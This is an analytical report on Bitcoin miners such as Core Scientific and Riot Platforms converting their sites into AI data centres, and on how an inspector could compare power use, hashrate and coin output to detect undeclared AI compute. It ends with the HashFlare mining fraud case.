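A conversion may also involve demolishing the mining hall. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Core Scientific disclosed that it had overstated the value of its property earlier in the year because of assets it had committed to demolish during conversions. At Pecos, it is replacing a mine with a new building of 431,000 square feet (40,000 square metres) for 185 MW of computers. In May, Core Scientific said the work had moved from groundworks to foundations and precast concrete walls were arriving. The project is closer to building a new data centre on the mine's land, using the mine's grid connection, than to converting the mine.

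The power distribution inside the building has to change. Core Scientific puts the traditional load of a rack (a cabinet of computers) in an ordinary data centre at 5 to 15 kW, whereas AI racks increasingly need 50 kW and often more than 100 kW. Mines also use a lot of power, but they spread it over thousands of separate machines, while an AI hall concentrates it in racks that have to sit close together so that the GPUs can exchange data quickly. That requires heavier cabling and different switchgear, the equipment that routes electricity and cuts it off in a fault.

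Cooling changes for the same reason. Most mines blow air through the machines. Air often can't remove heat fast enough from a rack drawing 100 kW, so builders run liquid through the racks, or combine liquid with air. Moving the heat out of the building requires pipes and pumps indoors and large cooling units outside.

A Bitcoin mine can do without backup power because its owner loses only the income from the hours when the electricity is off. Some of Core Scientific's power contracts allow the supplier to interrupt the supply. A tenant running one job on thousands of GPUs loses much more in an interruption, because the job may have to restart from its last saved state. Core Scientific therefore installs generators at its hosting sites to take over when the grid fails.

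The new hall also needs better data connections than a mine, which can run on an ordinary internet connection. For Pecos, the company is adding redundant fibre and a new connection point in Midland, Texas, linked to the campus. Tenants also expect tighter physical security than a mine needs.

The conversion time depends on equipment deliveries as much as on construction. High-voltage transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems can take 12 to 18 months or longer to arrive. Core Scientific has started ordering them before it has a tenant, and says this lets it offer a working hall in 12 to 14 months. It has been slower so far. By May 2026, nearly two years after the 200 MW contract, it had delivered 243 MW to CoreWeave, and delivery of the full 590 MW will have taken about two years from the last option.

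The cost per megawatt is hard to work out from the accounts. From April to September 2026, the company spent $1.78 billion on property, equipment and land, and its billed capacity grew by 260 MW, which gives about $6.9 million per megawatt. The true figure could be well above or below that, because some of the money went on land and unfinished sites, the company had paid for some of the work on the new capacity earlier, and tenants reimburse part of the construction cost.

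### What an outsider could see

A project like Pecos would be easy to see in satellite images. Pictures taken a few months apart would show cleared ground, foundations and then a building the size of five or six football pitches. Later pictures should show cooling units and generators beside it. Mines are often plain sheds or rows of containers, so a building of this kind on a mine's land would be a strong sign that the owner planned to use the power for something other than mining.

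Permits could give earlier warning of a conversion, because construction on this scale usually needs local approval and large generators usually need an air-quality permit. Some mines generate their own electricity around the clock because it is cheap, but a mine would have little reason to install generators that can power the whole site and are permitted only for emergencies. The gas pipeline that Core Scientific is building to Pecos is more ambiguous, since a miner might want one too.

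Some equipment orders are also better evidence of a conversion than others. A growing mine needs transformers and switchgear just as an AI site does, but it has less use for the cooling systems that AI racks need, although some mines cool their machines with liquid. A cancelled order for mining chips is also a useful clue, but outsiders know about the Block order only because both companies announced it and Core Scientific then reported the loss to its shareholders.

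If an owner kept the old building, nobody could tell from above whether the machines inside were ASICs or GPUs. Electricity use might not reveal the change either, because the site could draw the same power before and after. When the Texas grid operator orders large customers to cut their load in an emergency, a miner switches machines off, while Core Scientific's hosting sites switch to their generators. Metered power drops in both cases, and only someone who could see or hear the generators would know that the computers were still running.

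State rules do little to separate mining from AI hosting. A Texas law of 2025 sets conditions for customers above 75 MW at a single site, whatever they use the electricity for. In Oklahoma, where Core Scientific has a site at Muskogee, a law in force since November 2024 requires any regulation of mining businesses to apply to traditional data centres too, and forbids discriminatory electricity rates for miners. The Oklahoma law was presumably meant to ensure fair treatment, but it may also allow a mine to become an AI site without moving to a different tariff or filling in a different form.

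New foundations and chillers are good evidence that an owner is converting a mine to AI, but a checker should give less weight to their absence. CoreWeave pays for reliable power and the densest racks because its customers demand them, though GPUs will run in a much cruder building.

The best evidence of Core Scientific's conversion is in its accounts, because the company reports its electricity costs by use. In the second quarter of 2025, AI hosting accounted for 9% of its spending on power for computing. A year later the share was 63%. This split is close to what someone checking a mining claim would most like to know, and satellites can't measure it. But accounts can be wrong. Core Scientific found the error in its accounting for demolished mining assets while it was changing auditors, after it had already published results for part of 2025.

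### Why a megawatt earns more from AI

A mine's revenue per megawatt depends on Bitcoin's price P, the network's hashrate H in terahashes per second (TH/s), and the mine's fleet efficiency e, which is the energy its machines use in joules per terahash (J/TH). One megawatt is a million joules a second, so it supports 10^6/e TH/s. Miners together earn about 450 new bitcoins a day, plus fees, so the mine's daily revenue per megawatt is about 450 × P × (10^6/e)/H.

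Another miner's results imply an average bitcoin price of about $72,000 in the third quarter of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026) reports that MARA produced 24.4 bitcoins a day that quarter, and that a 37% fall in the average price reduced its revenue by $94.8 million. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* gives an average network hashrate of 957 EH/s in the second quarter. At $72,000 a bitcoin, all the world's miners share about $32 million a day before fees.

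Core Scientific valued the 437 MW of hosting capacity it was billing in mid-July at about $635 million a year, or $1.45 million per megawatt. That seems to exclude the tenant's electricity, because the company bills power separately and its third-quarter colocation revenue, annualized, was $862 million, well above the "more than $700 million" it gives for the 485 MW.

| Use of one megawatt for a year | Revenue | Left after electricity at $50/MWh |
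|---|---|---|
| Mining at 25 J/TH | $0.49 million | $0.06 million |
| Mining at 20 J/TH | $0.62 million | $0.18 million |
| Mining at 15 J/TH | $0.82 million | $0.39 million |
| Hosting CoreWeave | $1.45 million | $1.45 million (the tenant pays for power) |

Core Scientific's own mining results are consistent with the table. In the second quarter, it earned $1.21 for each dollar it spent on electricity. At $50 per MWh, that would be about $0.53 million per megawatt a year, which is between the rows for 20 and 25 J/TH.

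This comparison somewhat overstates hosting's advantage, because CoreWeave pays for the megawatts that reach its computers, and Core Scientific plans about 1.55 MW of grid connection for each of those. Per megawatt of grid connection, hosting earns about $0.94 million, which is still about 1.5 times what a mine running at 20 J/TH earns before power costs. Running costs also take about a fifth of hosting revenue, excluding the electricity costs passed through to CoreWeave.

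If a hall costs $7 million per megawatt to build, interest at 7.75%, the rate on the bonds Core Scientific sold in May, comes to $0.54 million a year. That still leaves roughly $0.6 million per megawatt of tenant capacity. A miner has capital costs too, since it must keep replacing machines that newer ones make uncompetitive.

Hosting also appeals to lenders. CoreWeave's lease runs for 12 years at agreed rates, and Core Scientific borrowed $3.3 billion against it. Mining income is poor security for a loan of that size because it changes with Bitcoin's price and other miners' hashrate. The AMD leases look even better than CoreWeave's, as they could bring in more than $14 billion over 15 years, or about $1.76 million per megawatt a year.

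When mining was the best use of a cheap 100 MW connection, a checker had little reason to doubt an owner who claimed to be mining. These figures show that an owner who mines with a good grid connection is now giving up income, so a checker can fairly ask why. There are many possible innocent reasons. For example, the site may be too remote for good fibre, its power may be too unreliable, or the owner may be unable to borrow enough to build a data centre.

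### The same shift at other miners

TheEnergyMag estimates that the combined hashrate of the listed miners it tracks fell 13.4% in six months, from 368.3 EH/s in the last quarter of 2025 to 344.4 EH/s in the first quarter of 2026 and 319.0 EH/s in the second. The hashrate of the whole network fell 10.6% over the same period, from 1,071 to 957 EH/s.

Bitdeer, which makes its own mining machines, increased its hashrate by 44% to 63.0 EH/s, partly offsetting the decline across the rest of the group. The others' combined hashrate fell by 21.2%, from 324.6 to 255.9 EH/s. At 20 J/TH, the lost hashrate had used about 1.4 GW.

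Not all of this power has necessarily gone to GPUs. TheEnergyMag blames poor mining profits as well as competition from AI, and some of the machines became too expensive to run. Cango, which started mining in late 2024, has been shutting down inefficient machines, renting out hashrate and moving to places with cheaper power. Its hashrate fell from 44.8 EH/s to an estimated 16.5 EH/s in six months.

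The last contraction of this kind came in 2021, when China banned mining and the network lost roughly half its hashrate. The machines moved abroad, and hashrate had almost fully recovered by December. Machines whose power now goes to a data centre may also be moved and run elsewhere, but this time the companies giving them up no longer plan to mine in the same buildings.

| Company | AI and hosting revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Progress |
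|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | $31.9 million | Earns rent from its Lake Mariner site; mining brought in only $12.8 million |
| Riot Platforms | $23.2 million | Still mainly a miner, with $113.7 million from mining |
| Bitdeer | $14 million | Sells AI cloud services while expanding its mining, which brought in $197.1 million |
| Keel Infrastructure | None yet | Has shut all its US mines to build data centres; still mines in Canada |
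| Cipher Digital | None yet | Cutting back its mining |

IREN is also giving up Bitcoin production, and CleanSpark has signed a lease worth $6.6 billion. MARA has been adding hashrate but is also working on two data centre leases. According to 24/7 Wall St., those leases could slip into 2027.

Keel is the most interesting of these for a checker because its American sites will, for a while, have neither miners nor tenants. Such a site should draw very little power, and if it drew a lot, the owner would have to explain what was using it. Core Scientific keeps mining until the new hall is ready, so it has no such gap, and a checker could learn less from its power use.

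### What a lease leaves open

Even the landlord of a converted site may not know what the GPUs are running. Core Scientific's customers control their own hardware, software and data. The company supplies electricity and cooling, so it knows how much power each tenant uses and when, but it does not need to look at the tenants' programs.

Core Scientific's filings and investor calls give the tenant's name, the capacity, the length of the lease, the expected revenue and the location of many of the halls. They describe the use only in broad terms, as AI, machine learning and other high-performance computing, which covers training the largest models, answering chatbot questions and running scientific simulations.

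The tenant's name also may not show who is using the computers. CoreWeave rents its GPUs to other companies, so a customer that doesn't appear in Core Scientific's accounts may decide what runs at Dalton or Denton. AMD could use its halls for its own engineering or make them available to buyers of its chips. To find out whether someone was training a model above a treaty limit, an inspector would have to identify Core Scientific's tenant and then any customer using the tenant's computers.

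The workload can't be inferred from rent either, because large colocation leases are commonly take-or-pay, so the tenant owes the same amount whether its computers are busy or idle. Electricity charges are better evidence of how heavily the computers are used. CoreWeave's came to $35.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, when its billed capacity averaged perhaps 310 MW. That would cover running the whole capacity nearly all the time if power cost about $50 per MWh, or about 70% of that usage at $75. But both training and a popular chatbot can keep GPUs busy, so telling training from inference requires much finer measurements.

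CoreWeave's 485 MW is close to the 500 MW of H100s that could reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest of the proposed limits, in about two months. A single job of that size is unlikely because CoreWeave has many customers and the chips are on five campuses, but nothing in the public accounts rules it out.

Core Scientific is a listed American company, so it has to tell investors about its main customer and its large losses. The listed miners that TheEnergyMag tracks make up only a third of Bitcoin's hashrate. Much of the rest belongs to private owners and foreign operators, many of whom publish no accounts. Miners outside that tracked group accounted for about 65 EH/s of the network's decline in hashrate in the first half of 2026, more than half the total. At 20 J/TH, that hashing would have used about 1.3 GW.

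Some of those miners must have switched off because they were losing money, and others may have moved their machines or cut back for the season. A few may have installed GPUs. A private owner who did so would have no cancelled chip order to report or tenant to name, and wouldn't have to publish an electricity bill broken down by use. A checker could still look for new buildings, cooling units and generators. If the owner kept the old halls and still claimed to be mining, the most direct test would be to ask for the hashrate that the site's electricity should produce.

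## Riot Platforms in Texas: checking hashrate against electricity

The number of hashes a Bitcoin mine computes per unit of electricity depends on its machines, and the number of bitcoins it earns per hash depends on the rest of the network. Someone who knows how much power a site uses can therefore estimate how many bitcoins it should earn and compare that with what the operator reports.

Riot Platforms is a good company for this check because it has published its hashrate, fleet efficiency, power costs and coin production in its reports to shareholders. However, it sued in 2024 to stop the federal survey of miners' electricity use. It mines at Rockdale and Corsicana in Texas, and in Kentucky.

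### From megawatts to bitcoins

A site's hashrate is the power that reaches its machines divided by their fleet efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH). Since 1 J/TH is the same as 1 MW per EH/s, machines that use 17.5 J/TH need 17.5 MW for each EH/s.

Suppose a site draws 100 MW, of which 5 MW goes to cooling, electrical losses and lighting. The other 95 MW reaches machines running at 17.5 J/TH, so the site should produce 95/17.5 = 5.43 EH/s.

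Every guess on the network has the same chance of success, so a site's expected share of the blocks equals its share of the hashrate. TheEnergyMag puts the network's average hashrate at 957 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026, which gives this site a 0.57% share. The network finds about 144 blocks a day, so the site can expect to find 0.82 blocks a day. At 3.125 bitcoins a block, that is about 2.6 bitcoins a day, plus users' transaction fees.

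| 95 MW of machine power at | Hashrate | Share of 957 EH/s | Blocks in 30 days | Bitcoins per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 J/TH | 5.43 EH/s | 0.57% | 24.5 | 2.55 |
| 20.2 J/TH (Riot's fleet, March 2026) | 4.70 EH/s | 0.49% | 21.2 | 2.21 |
| 30 J/TH | 3.17 EH/s | 0.33% | 14.3 | 1.49 |

Someone who knows only how many coins were mined can also work backwards to estimate the hashrate, and from that the power the machines used.

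Analysts estimate the network's hashrate from how quickly blocks arrive, and the estimates vary from day to day. Bitfinex's *Miners Pivoting to AI* (2026) cites a peak of roughly 1,160 EH/s in October 2025, 8% above TheEnergyMag's average for that quarter, so a checker who used the peak would expect too few coins. An average over the period when the coins were mined is usually accurate enough. A more exact method replaces the network's hashrate with the target T, which anyone can look up. A site that makes N guesses should find N × T/2^256 blocks, whatever other miners are doing.

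### Luck and old machines

An honest site can miss its expected output through bad luck. Each guess succeeds or fails independently and successes are extremely rare, so the number of blocks follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The 5.43 EH/s site would find an average of 24.5 blocks in 30 days, with a standard deviation of about 5, or 20% of the average. It could find 15 blocks one month and 34 the next by chance. Over a year it would find an average of 298 blocks, with a standard deviation of 17, or 6%.

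If a fraction f of the expected hashing is missing, the shortfall reaches two standard deviations once the expected number of blocks is about 4/f². A 60% shortfall therefore takes 11 expected blocks to detect, or two weeks at this site, while a 10% shortfall takes 400, or about 16 months. This makes block counts a good check for a mine that is mostly fake but a poor one for a mine that diverts a little of its power. Share counts, if the checker can get them, remove nearly all of this uncertainty.

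Uncertainty about fleet efficiency is a worse problem, because waiting longer doesn't reduce it. If the site's machines use 30 J/TH, the same 95 MW yields only 3.17 EH/s and about 1.5 bitcoins a day. A checker who sees 1.5 bitcoins a day can't tell whether old machines are using all 95 MW, or newer ones are using 55 MW and something else is using the other 40 MW.

Purchase records can narrow this down. Riot Platforms' *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2026) lists orders placed between 2023 and 2025 for 49.2 EH/s of machines from the manufacturer MicroBT, for about $779.5 million. A checker could use orders like these to look up each model's rated power consumption, then count the machines in the hall.

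Electricity prices can also help test an operator's claims. At the bitcoin price of $72,000 and network hashrate of 957 EH/s used for Core Scientific, machines at 30 J/TH earn about $47 for each megawatt-hour they use. An operator that paid $50 per MWh and claimed to run a whole fleet of them would, if the claim were true, be losing money on electricity alone.

### Riot's figures for early 2026

*Riot Announces First Quarter 2026 Production and Operations Updates* (Riot Platforms, 2026) reports an average operating hashrate of 36.4 EH/s, a fleet efficiency of 20.2 J/TH and production of 1,473 bitcoins. At that efficiency, the machines needed 36.4 × 20.2 = 735 MW.

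Riot doesn't publish its metered load, but it can be estimated from the company's power costs. According to the quarterly report, power for mining cost $72.3 million. Credits for switching off when prices were high reduced this to $51.3 million, and the average price after credits was 3.0 cents per kWh. Dividing the net cost by this price gives 1.71 TWh, or an average of 792 MW over the quarter's 2,160 hours. Because the price is rounded to a tenth of a cent, the true average could be between 779 and 805 MW.

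By this estimate, 93% of the electricity reached the machines, close to the 95% at the imaginary site. The other 57 MW is normal for cooling and electrical losses at this scale. If 95% had reached the machines, their efficiency would have been 20.7 J/TH, about 2% worse than Riot's figure. This difference isn't surprising, because Riot gives its efficiency for the last day of the quarter, when it had just installed new machines.

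Riot's reported bitcoin production matches its hashrate even more closely. Riot had 3.67% of a network hashrate that averaged 993 EH/s. The network should produce 12,960 blocks in 90 days, and Riot's share of those is 475 blocks, or 1,485 bitcoins, which is 0.8% more than it reported.

The same calculation works for two months of the previous quarter, with figures from Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces November 2025 Production and Operations Updates* (2025) and TheEnergyMag's quarterly average for the network.

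| Period | Riot's average hashrate | Network average | Expected bitcoins | Reported bitcoins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 33.2 EH/s | 1,071 EH/s | 432 | 437 | +1.1% |
| November 2025 | 34.6 EH/s | 1,071 EH/s | 436 | 428 | −1.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 36.4 EH/s | 993 EH/s | 1,485 | 1,473 | −0.8% |

These differences are smaller than luck would produce for a miner working alone at Riot's scale, whose coin count would have a standard deviation of about 8% in a month and 5% in a quarter. Riot mines through a pool, and the close match suggests that its coin count is effectively the pool's measurement of its hashrate.

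Riot Platforms (2026) reports mining 1,587 bitcoins in the second quarter, but its results announcement doesn't include an average hashrate. The number of coins implies 37.1 EH/s, or 749 MW of machine power at 20.2 J/TH. If 93% of the electricity again reached the machines, the net power cost of $63.4 million equals about 3.6 cents per kWh. That fits the company's statement that its power had become more expensive, but the company didn't publish a price, so this is only a plausibility check.

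Coin counts are safer to use than revenue. Riot states in its quarterly report that bitcoin averaged $68,223 in the first quarter, but that is almost exactly the value per coin of its holdings on 31 March. Dividing its mining revenue by its production gives $75,964 per coin. Converting revenue into coins at the stated average would give 1,640 coins, about 11% too many.

The main weakness of this check is that Riot supplies every number except the network's hashrate. The figures are unaudited, and false ones could agree just as well. A real check would require power readings from the utility and evidence of the coins from outside the company, for instance from tracing the pool's payouts. Still, the agreement shows that an honest miner's numbers fit together to within 2 or 3%, so the method's imprecision wouldn't explain a discrepancy of a third in another operator's numbers.

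### Unexplained power

If the operator of the imaginary 100 MW site could prove only 2 EH/s of hashing, that would account for 35 of the 95 MW at 17.5 J/TH, leaving 60 MW unexplained.

If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.3 kW, 60 MW could run about 46,000 H100-class chips. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 63 days, enough to exceed several of the limits proposed for a treaty.

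Old machines, which the operator might offer as an explanation, can't account for all the unexplained power on their own. At 30 J/TH, 2 EH/s uses 60 MW, which still leaves 35 MW unexplained. To use all 95 MW, the fleet would have to average 47.5 J/TH. At that efficiency it would earn about $30 per MWh, roughly what Riot pays for electricity.

Unexplained power use could have a cause other than AI, such as a faulty meter, a neighbouring factory on the same connection or machines that are switched on but not hashing properly. The calculation only gives the checker a number of megawatts to ask about.

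The check also works much better at a small site than across a large company. In Riot's first-quarter figures, 57 MW went to something other than hashing, almost as much as the 60 MW in the example. A gap that size would be obvious at a 100 MW site, but it is ordinary overhead for three locations totaling 792 MW, and there is no reason to suspect Riot of anything. Still, a company-wide check couldn't have ruled out a 10 MW cluster, because rounding in the electricity price alone adds an uncertainty of ±13 MW.

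### Switching off when power is expensive

Riot often shuts down some of its machines to save or earn money, a practice called curtailment. It describes three ways of doing this in its quarterly report.

At Rockdale, Riot has contracts to buy 345 MW at fixed prices, some until October 2027 and the rest until April 2030. When the market price is high enough, Riot stops mining, sells the power back and receives the difference between the market price and its fixed price as a credit.

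Riot also sells the grid operator the right to reduce Riot's load on demand. Riot earns this money whether or not the operator uses that right, but its machines have to be running so that there is load to reduce.

Riot tries to be off when demand on the Texas grid peaks in each of June, July, August and September. Its load at those four peaks affects its transmission charges for the following year.

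The first of these lets a checker predict when a miner should be off. In early 2026, Riot earned $111.9 million from mining, using about 1.71 TWh of electricity. That is about $65 of revenue per MWh, so whenever the market price was higher, Riot would have earned more by selling the power than by using it. The grid operator publishes its prices, so a checker can list these hours for a Texas miner with similar contracts and machines.

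Riot's power credits vary a lot with the season and the weather. They came to $12.6 million in July 2025, according to the company's figure as carried by Quiver Quantitative. Riot's *Riot Announces July 2025 Production and Operations Updates* shows that only 30.2 of its 35.5 EH/s was running on average that month. On its earnings call for that quarter, Riot put the quarter's total credits at $31 million. The September figures below come from Riot's *Riot Announces October 2025 Production and Operations Updates*, and those for the third quarter of 2026 come from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026).

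| Period | Credits for switching off or offering to | Average hashrate as a share of installed hashrate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $12.6 million, excluding demand-response payments | 85% |
| September 2025 | $1.4 million | 88% |
| November 2025 | $2.3 million | 95% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $21.0 million | About 90% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $10.1 million | Not reported |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $24.7 million | Not reported |

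The power credits are a poor guide to how long the machines were off. In June 2025 Riot ran 84% of its installed hashrate, slightly less than in July, but its credits were only $3.8 million. Broken machines also lower the average hashrate, and the savings on transmission appear in the next year's bills.

Riot divides the same credits differently in two documents. In its April update, it attributes $13.5 million of the first quarter's $21.0 million to curtailment and $7.5 million to demand-response programmes. In the quarterly report four weeks later, it attributes $20.9 million to switching off by choice and only $0.1 million to demand response. The split matters to a checker because a miner can collect demand-response payments without switching anything off.

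Hourly data would be far more useful. If a site is only mining, its metered load and its hashrate should fall in the same hours and recover together. The checker would need the pool's record of shares, because the imaginary site finds fewer than one block a day, which is too few for an hourly comparison.

A full shutdown reveals more than the calculation from fleet efficiency, because the checker can read any non-mining load directly off the meter without knowing what machines the miner owns. When a 100 MW site that only mines stops hashing, its load should drop to the few megawatts that pumps, offices and idle equipment use. If the site also had 60 MW of GPUs that kept running, the meter would stay above 60 MW.

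The drop also gives the fleet's efficiency. If the load falls by 95 MW as hashrate falls by 5.43 EH/s, the machines and any cooling that stopped with them were using 17.5 J/TH. A checker with data from several partial shutdowns can plot load against hashrate and fit a straight line. The slope is the energy used per unit of hashing, and the load at zero hashrate is the part not due to mining.

Some honest miners don't provide this evidence, because a miner with a fixed electricity price and no right to resell power has little reason to stop when the market price rises. The checker could ask such a miner to switch off for an hour, which would cost a 5.43 EH/s mine about a tenth of a bitcoin.

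### If AI sites switch off too

AI sites can also reduce their load. A training job can save its state and pause, an operator can send users' requests to a data centre elsewhere, and Core Scientific's hosting halls can switch to generators. AI companies competing for scarce grid connections have good reason to accept interruptions to get power sooner. A drop in load when electricity is expensive is therefore weaker evidence of mining than it was when only miners were likely to cut back.

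This is a good argument against relying on the meter alone. It is much weaker against comparing load with hashrate, because pausing a GPU cluster doesn't lower the site's Bitcoin hashrate. If a site's load fell by 95 MW and its hashrate by only 2 EH/s, the operator would again have to explain an apparent efficiency of 47.5 J/TH.

The comparison works poorly when the AI load is small and flexible. Suppose 85 MW of the machine power went to mining at 17.5 J/TH and 10 MW went to GPUs that paused in the same hours as the miners. The apparent efficiency would be 19.6 J/TH, well within the normal range for a mining fleet. Riot's own fleet improved from 22.3 to 20.5 J/TH in the year to November 2025. A checker would have to inspect the machines to find out what caused a difference that small.

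Another clue is the power price at which a site shuts down. One that does so on dozens of ordinary afternoons when power is expensive is behaving like a mine, because AI computing earns much more per MWh. CoreWeave had revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a TheEnergyMag headline. Even if it had used 2,000 MW throughout the quarter, more than twice what it reported for the end of 2025, it would have earned about $590 per MWh. Riot earned $65 per MWh in the first quarter. An AI company has little reason to stop work because power costs $80 per MWh, though it may stop in a grid emergency or when its contract requires it.

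This clue depends on who bears the cost of pausing. A landlord might pay a tenant to pause, or a company might have spare GPUs it has no better use for. But if a supposed mine ran at full power through hours when the electricity market paid several times what mining could earn, a checker would have good reason to ask for its electricity contract.

### Rockdale as a mixed site

Riot's Rockdale site is now both a mine and an AI hosting site. AMD leased 25 MW there in January 2026 and had received all of it by the end of June. It has since leased another 25 MW, with 10 MW due in November 2026 and 15 MW in May 2027, not counting power for cooling.

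In August, Riot announced a 20-year lease for another 191 MW at Rockdale, half of it due in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. Riot describes the tenant only as a leading frontier AI lab, but TheEnergyMag identifies it as Anthropic in a headline.

Rockdale would have been hard to check from its capacity even before any of this happened. The table compares the power each Riot location could draw in March 2026 with the power its average first-quarter hashrate needed at the company-wide efficiency of 20.2 J/TH.

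| Location | Developed power capacity | Average hashrate | Power for hashing | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockdale | 700 MW | 14.1 EH/s | 285 MW | 41% |
| Corsicana | 400 MW | 15.4 EH/s | 311 MW | 78% |
| Kentucky | 162 MW | 7.0 EH/s | 141 MW | 87% |

Rockdale's capacity exceeded what its hashrate required by more than 400 MW. Most of that spare capacity must have been idle, because Riot's electricity bill covers only about 57 MW beyond what its hashing used at all its locations. Without the bill, an outsider might have concluded that the full 400 MW was going to something other than mining. Outsiders can't make this check on a private company that doesn't publish its electricity bill.

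The company-wide efficiency of 20.2 J/TH is also wrong for at least one location. At that efficiency, the 9.0 EH/s Riot had installed in Kentucky at the end of March would need 182 MW, but the sites there can draw only 162 MW. Unless Riot installed more machines than it can power, its Kentucky machines average 18 J/TH or less, and its Texas machines must be less efficient than the company-wide average. Testing the claim for Rockdale therefore requires the efficiency of Rockdale's own fleet.

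Riot's accounts report electricity costs separately for mining and for its data centre business. In the first quarter of 2026, mining used $72.3 million worth of electricity and the data centre business used $27,000 worth. At Rockdale's average price of 3.1 cents per kWh, $27,000 pays for an average of about 0.4 MW over the quarter, although AMD had 5 MW available from January.

Revenue would have given a very different impression. The data centre business brought in 20% of Riot's revenue that quarter, but Bitfinex points out that most of this was reimbursement for construction work. 品傳媒 reports that by the third quarter, AMD's variable rent, which includes its electricity, was about $0.5 million. At the same price, that would pay for at most about 7 MW of the 25 MW AMD was renting.

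If Riot had kept the AMD lease secret, its quarterly totals wouldn't have revealed it. Even at full use, the lease's 25 MW is less than half of the 57 MW that went to overhead. AMD's halls could hold about 19,000 H100-class chips, which would take about five months to reach 10^26 operations.

A checker could do much better with separate meters. The operator of a declared mixed site states how much power goes to mining and how much goes to tenants. The checker can test the mining figure against hashrate, then see whether the remaining power matches the tenants' meters plus a reasonable allowance for cooling. When Riot curtails its mining, the site's total power use should fall to roughly the tenants' load, which gives a second measurement of that load.

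The precision of this check depends on how much mining is left. With 285 MW of hashing, a 5% error in fleet efficiency throws off the estimate of mining power by about 14 MW, more than a 10,000-chip cluster needs. With 50 MW of hashing, the same error is 2.5 MW. As a site converts to AI, a treaty inspector can verify its mining power more easily, but mining power becomes a smaller part of what the inspector wants to know.

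Conversion is likely to go further at Corsicana than at Rockdale. On 4 November 2026, Riot announced a 15-year lease for 910 MW there, as reported in NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026). According to 品傳媒, the tenant is the same AI lab as at Rockdale. Riot is to deliver 400 MW in September 2027, 200 MW in January 2028 and 310 MW in July 2028.

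In its April report, Riot expected the finished campus to have about 1,000 MW. Unless Riot has secured more power, a tenant using 910 MW for computers alone would leave too little to run the 400 MW mine. 910 MW could run 700,000 H100-class chips at 1.3 kW each. Those chips would reach 10^27 operations, the loosest proposed limit, in about six weeks.

During the changeover, Corsicana's total load may reveal very little, because GPUs can take up power as fast as the mine releases it. A drop in hashrate would show the change, since each EH/s lost frees about 20 MW for other uses. A checker with the pool's records and the campus's meter readings could track the freed power month by month.

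## HashFlare: a mining business without the machines

A dishonest company could invent figures as consistent as Riot's. HashFlare, an Estonian company, sold the public shares in its mining between 2015 and 2019, but most of the mining it reported never happened. In February 2025, its founders, Sergei Potapenko and Ivan Turõgin, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

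### From selling machines to selling hashrate

Potapenko and Turõgin began in December 2013 with HashCoins, which claimed to manufacture mining machines and took full payment in advance. According to CoinDesk's *Two Estonian Citizens Charged With Running a Series of Crypto Scams* (2022), prosecutors alleged that the company only resold other makers' machines and found reasons to delay most deliveries. Reddick writes in *Estonians behind $577 million cryptomining fraud sentenced to 16 months* that HashCoins never had enough stock to fill its orders.

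In May 2015, as complaints mounted, the founders started HashFlare and told HashCoins customers that it would convert their orders into "remote mining services". Customers now paid for an amount of hashrate, HashFlare said it would run the machines, and its website showed what each customer's share had earned. New customers could buy contracts too.

This change took away customers' best way to check that they were getting what they paid for. Someone who buys a mining machine notices if it doesn't arrive and can measure its hashrate if it does, while someone who rents hashrate may see only a balance on a web page.

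Selling hashrate without machines can be profitable even for an operator who pays customers in full. From mid-2016 to 2020 the Bitcoin network created about 1,800 coins a day, so a customer with 10 TH/s on a 5 EH/s network was due 0.0036 bitcoins a day before fees. If the network's hashrate then grew tenfold, the contract would earn a tenth as many coins. An operator with no machines could keep the purchase price and buy the shrinking number of coins it owed, though a rise in bitcoin's price would make those coins more expensive.

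### The figures and the sentences

HashFlare mined bitcoin with less than 1% of the computing power it claimed, according to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Estonian citizens arrested in $575 million cryptocurrency fraud and money laundering* (2022). The indictment put the share below 3% for Ethereum and other coins, according to The Verge's *Hashflare crypto mining alleged scam arrests* (2022).

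In 2022 prosecutors said that HashFlare had sold more than $550 million in contracts and that its founders had raised at least $25 million for Polybius, an online bank that never opened. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Estonian Nationals Plead Guilty in $577M Cryptocurrency Fraud Scheme* later put HashFlare's sales alone at more than $577 million.

The 1% figure is less certain than the sales total. When the department announced the pleas and the sentences, it said only that HashFlare lacked the computing capacity for the "vast majority" of the mining it claimed. Potapenko's law firm, Reed Smith (2025), says the plea agreement removed incorrect allegations from the indictment, but the firm doesn't list them. After the sentencing, Reddick still repeated the 1% and 3% figures from court documents.

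The two sides agree on the facts that matter most for checking a mining claim. The defence said in a statement after the pleas, carried by BeInCrypto, that the business "did in fact mine crypto, but not as much as it had promised". It also conceded that the business sometimes repaid customers with coins bought on the open market.

On 12 August 2025, Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced both men to the 16 months they had already spent in custody, a $25,000 fine and 360 hours of community service. Prosecutors had asked for ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Estonian fraud defendants sentenced for $577 million fraud scheme*. The men also forfeited assets worth more than $450 million, including mining machines. The *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington records that the court dismissed the other 17 counts against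 Turõgin and gave him three years of supervised release.

The government appealed the sentences, but the appeals court let prosecutors withdraw the appeal, Perera (2026) reported in June in *Feds End Appeal Of No-Prison Decisions In $577M Crypto Case*. As of September 2026, the government had hired a firm to repay customers from the forfeited money but had not opened applications, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Sergei Potapenko and Ivan Turogin*.

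The acting US attorney said that the vast majority of customers lost money, but Reed Smith argues that customers received the correct rate of return for mining, in coins now worth more than $5 billion. Both could be partly right, because bitcoin's price rose so much that coins worth less than the contract price when HashFlare paid them out could be worth far more than that by 2025.

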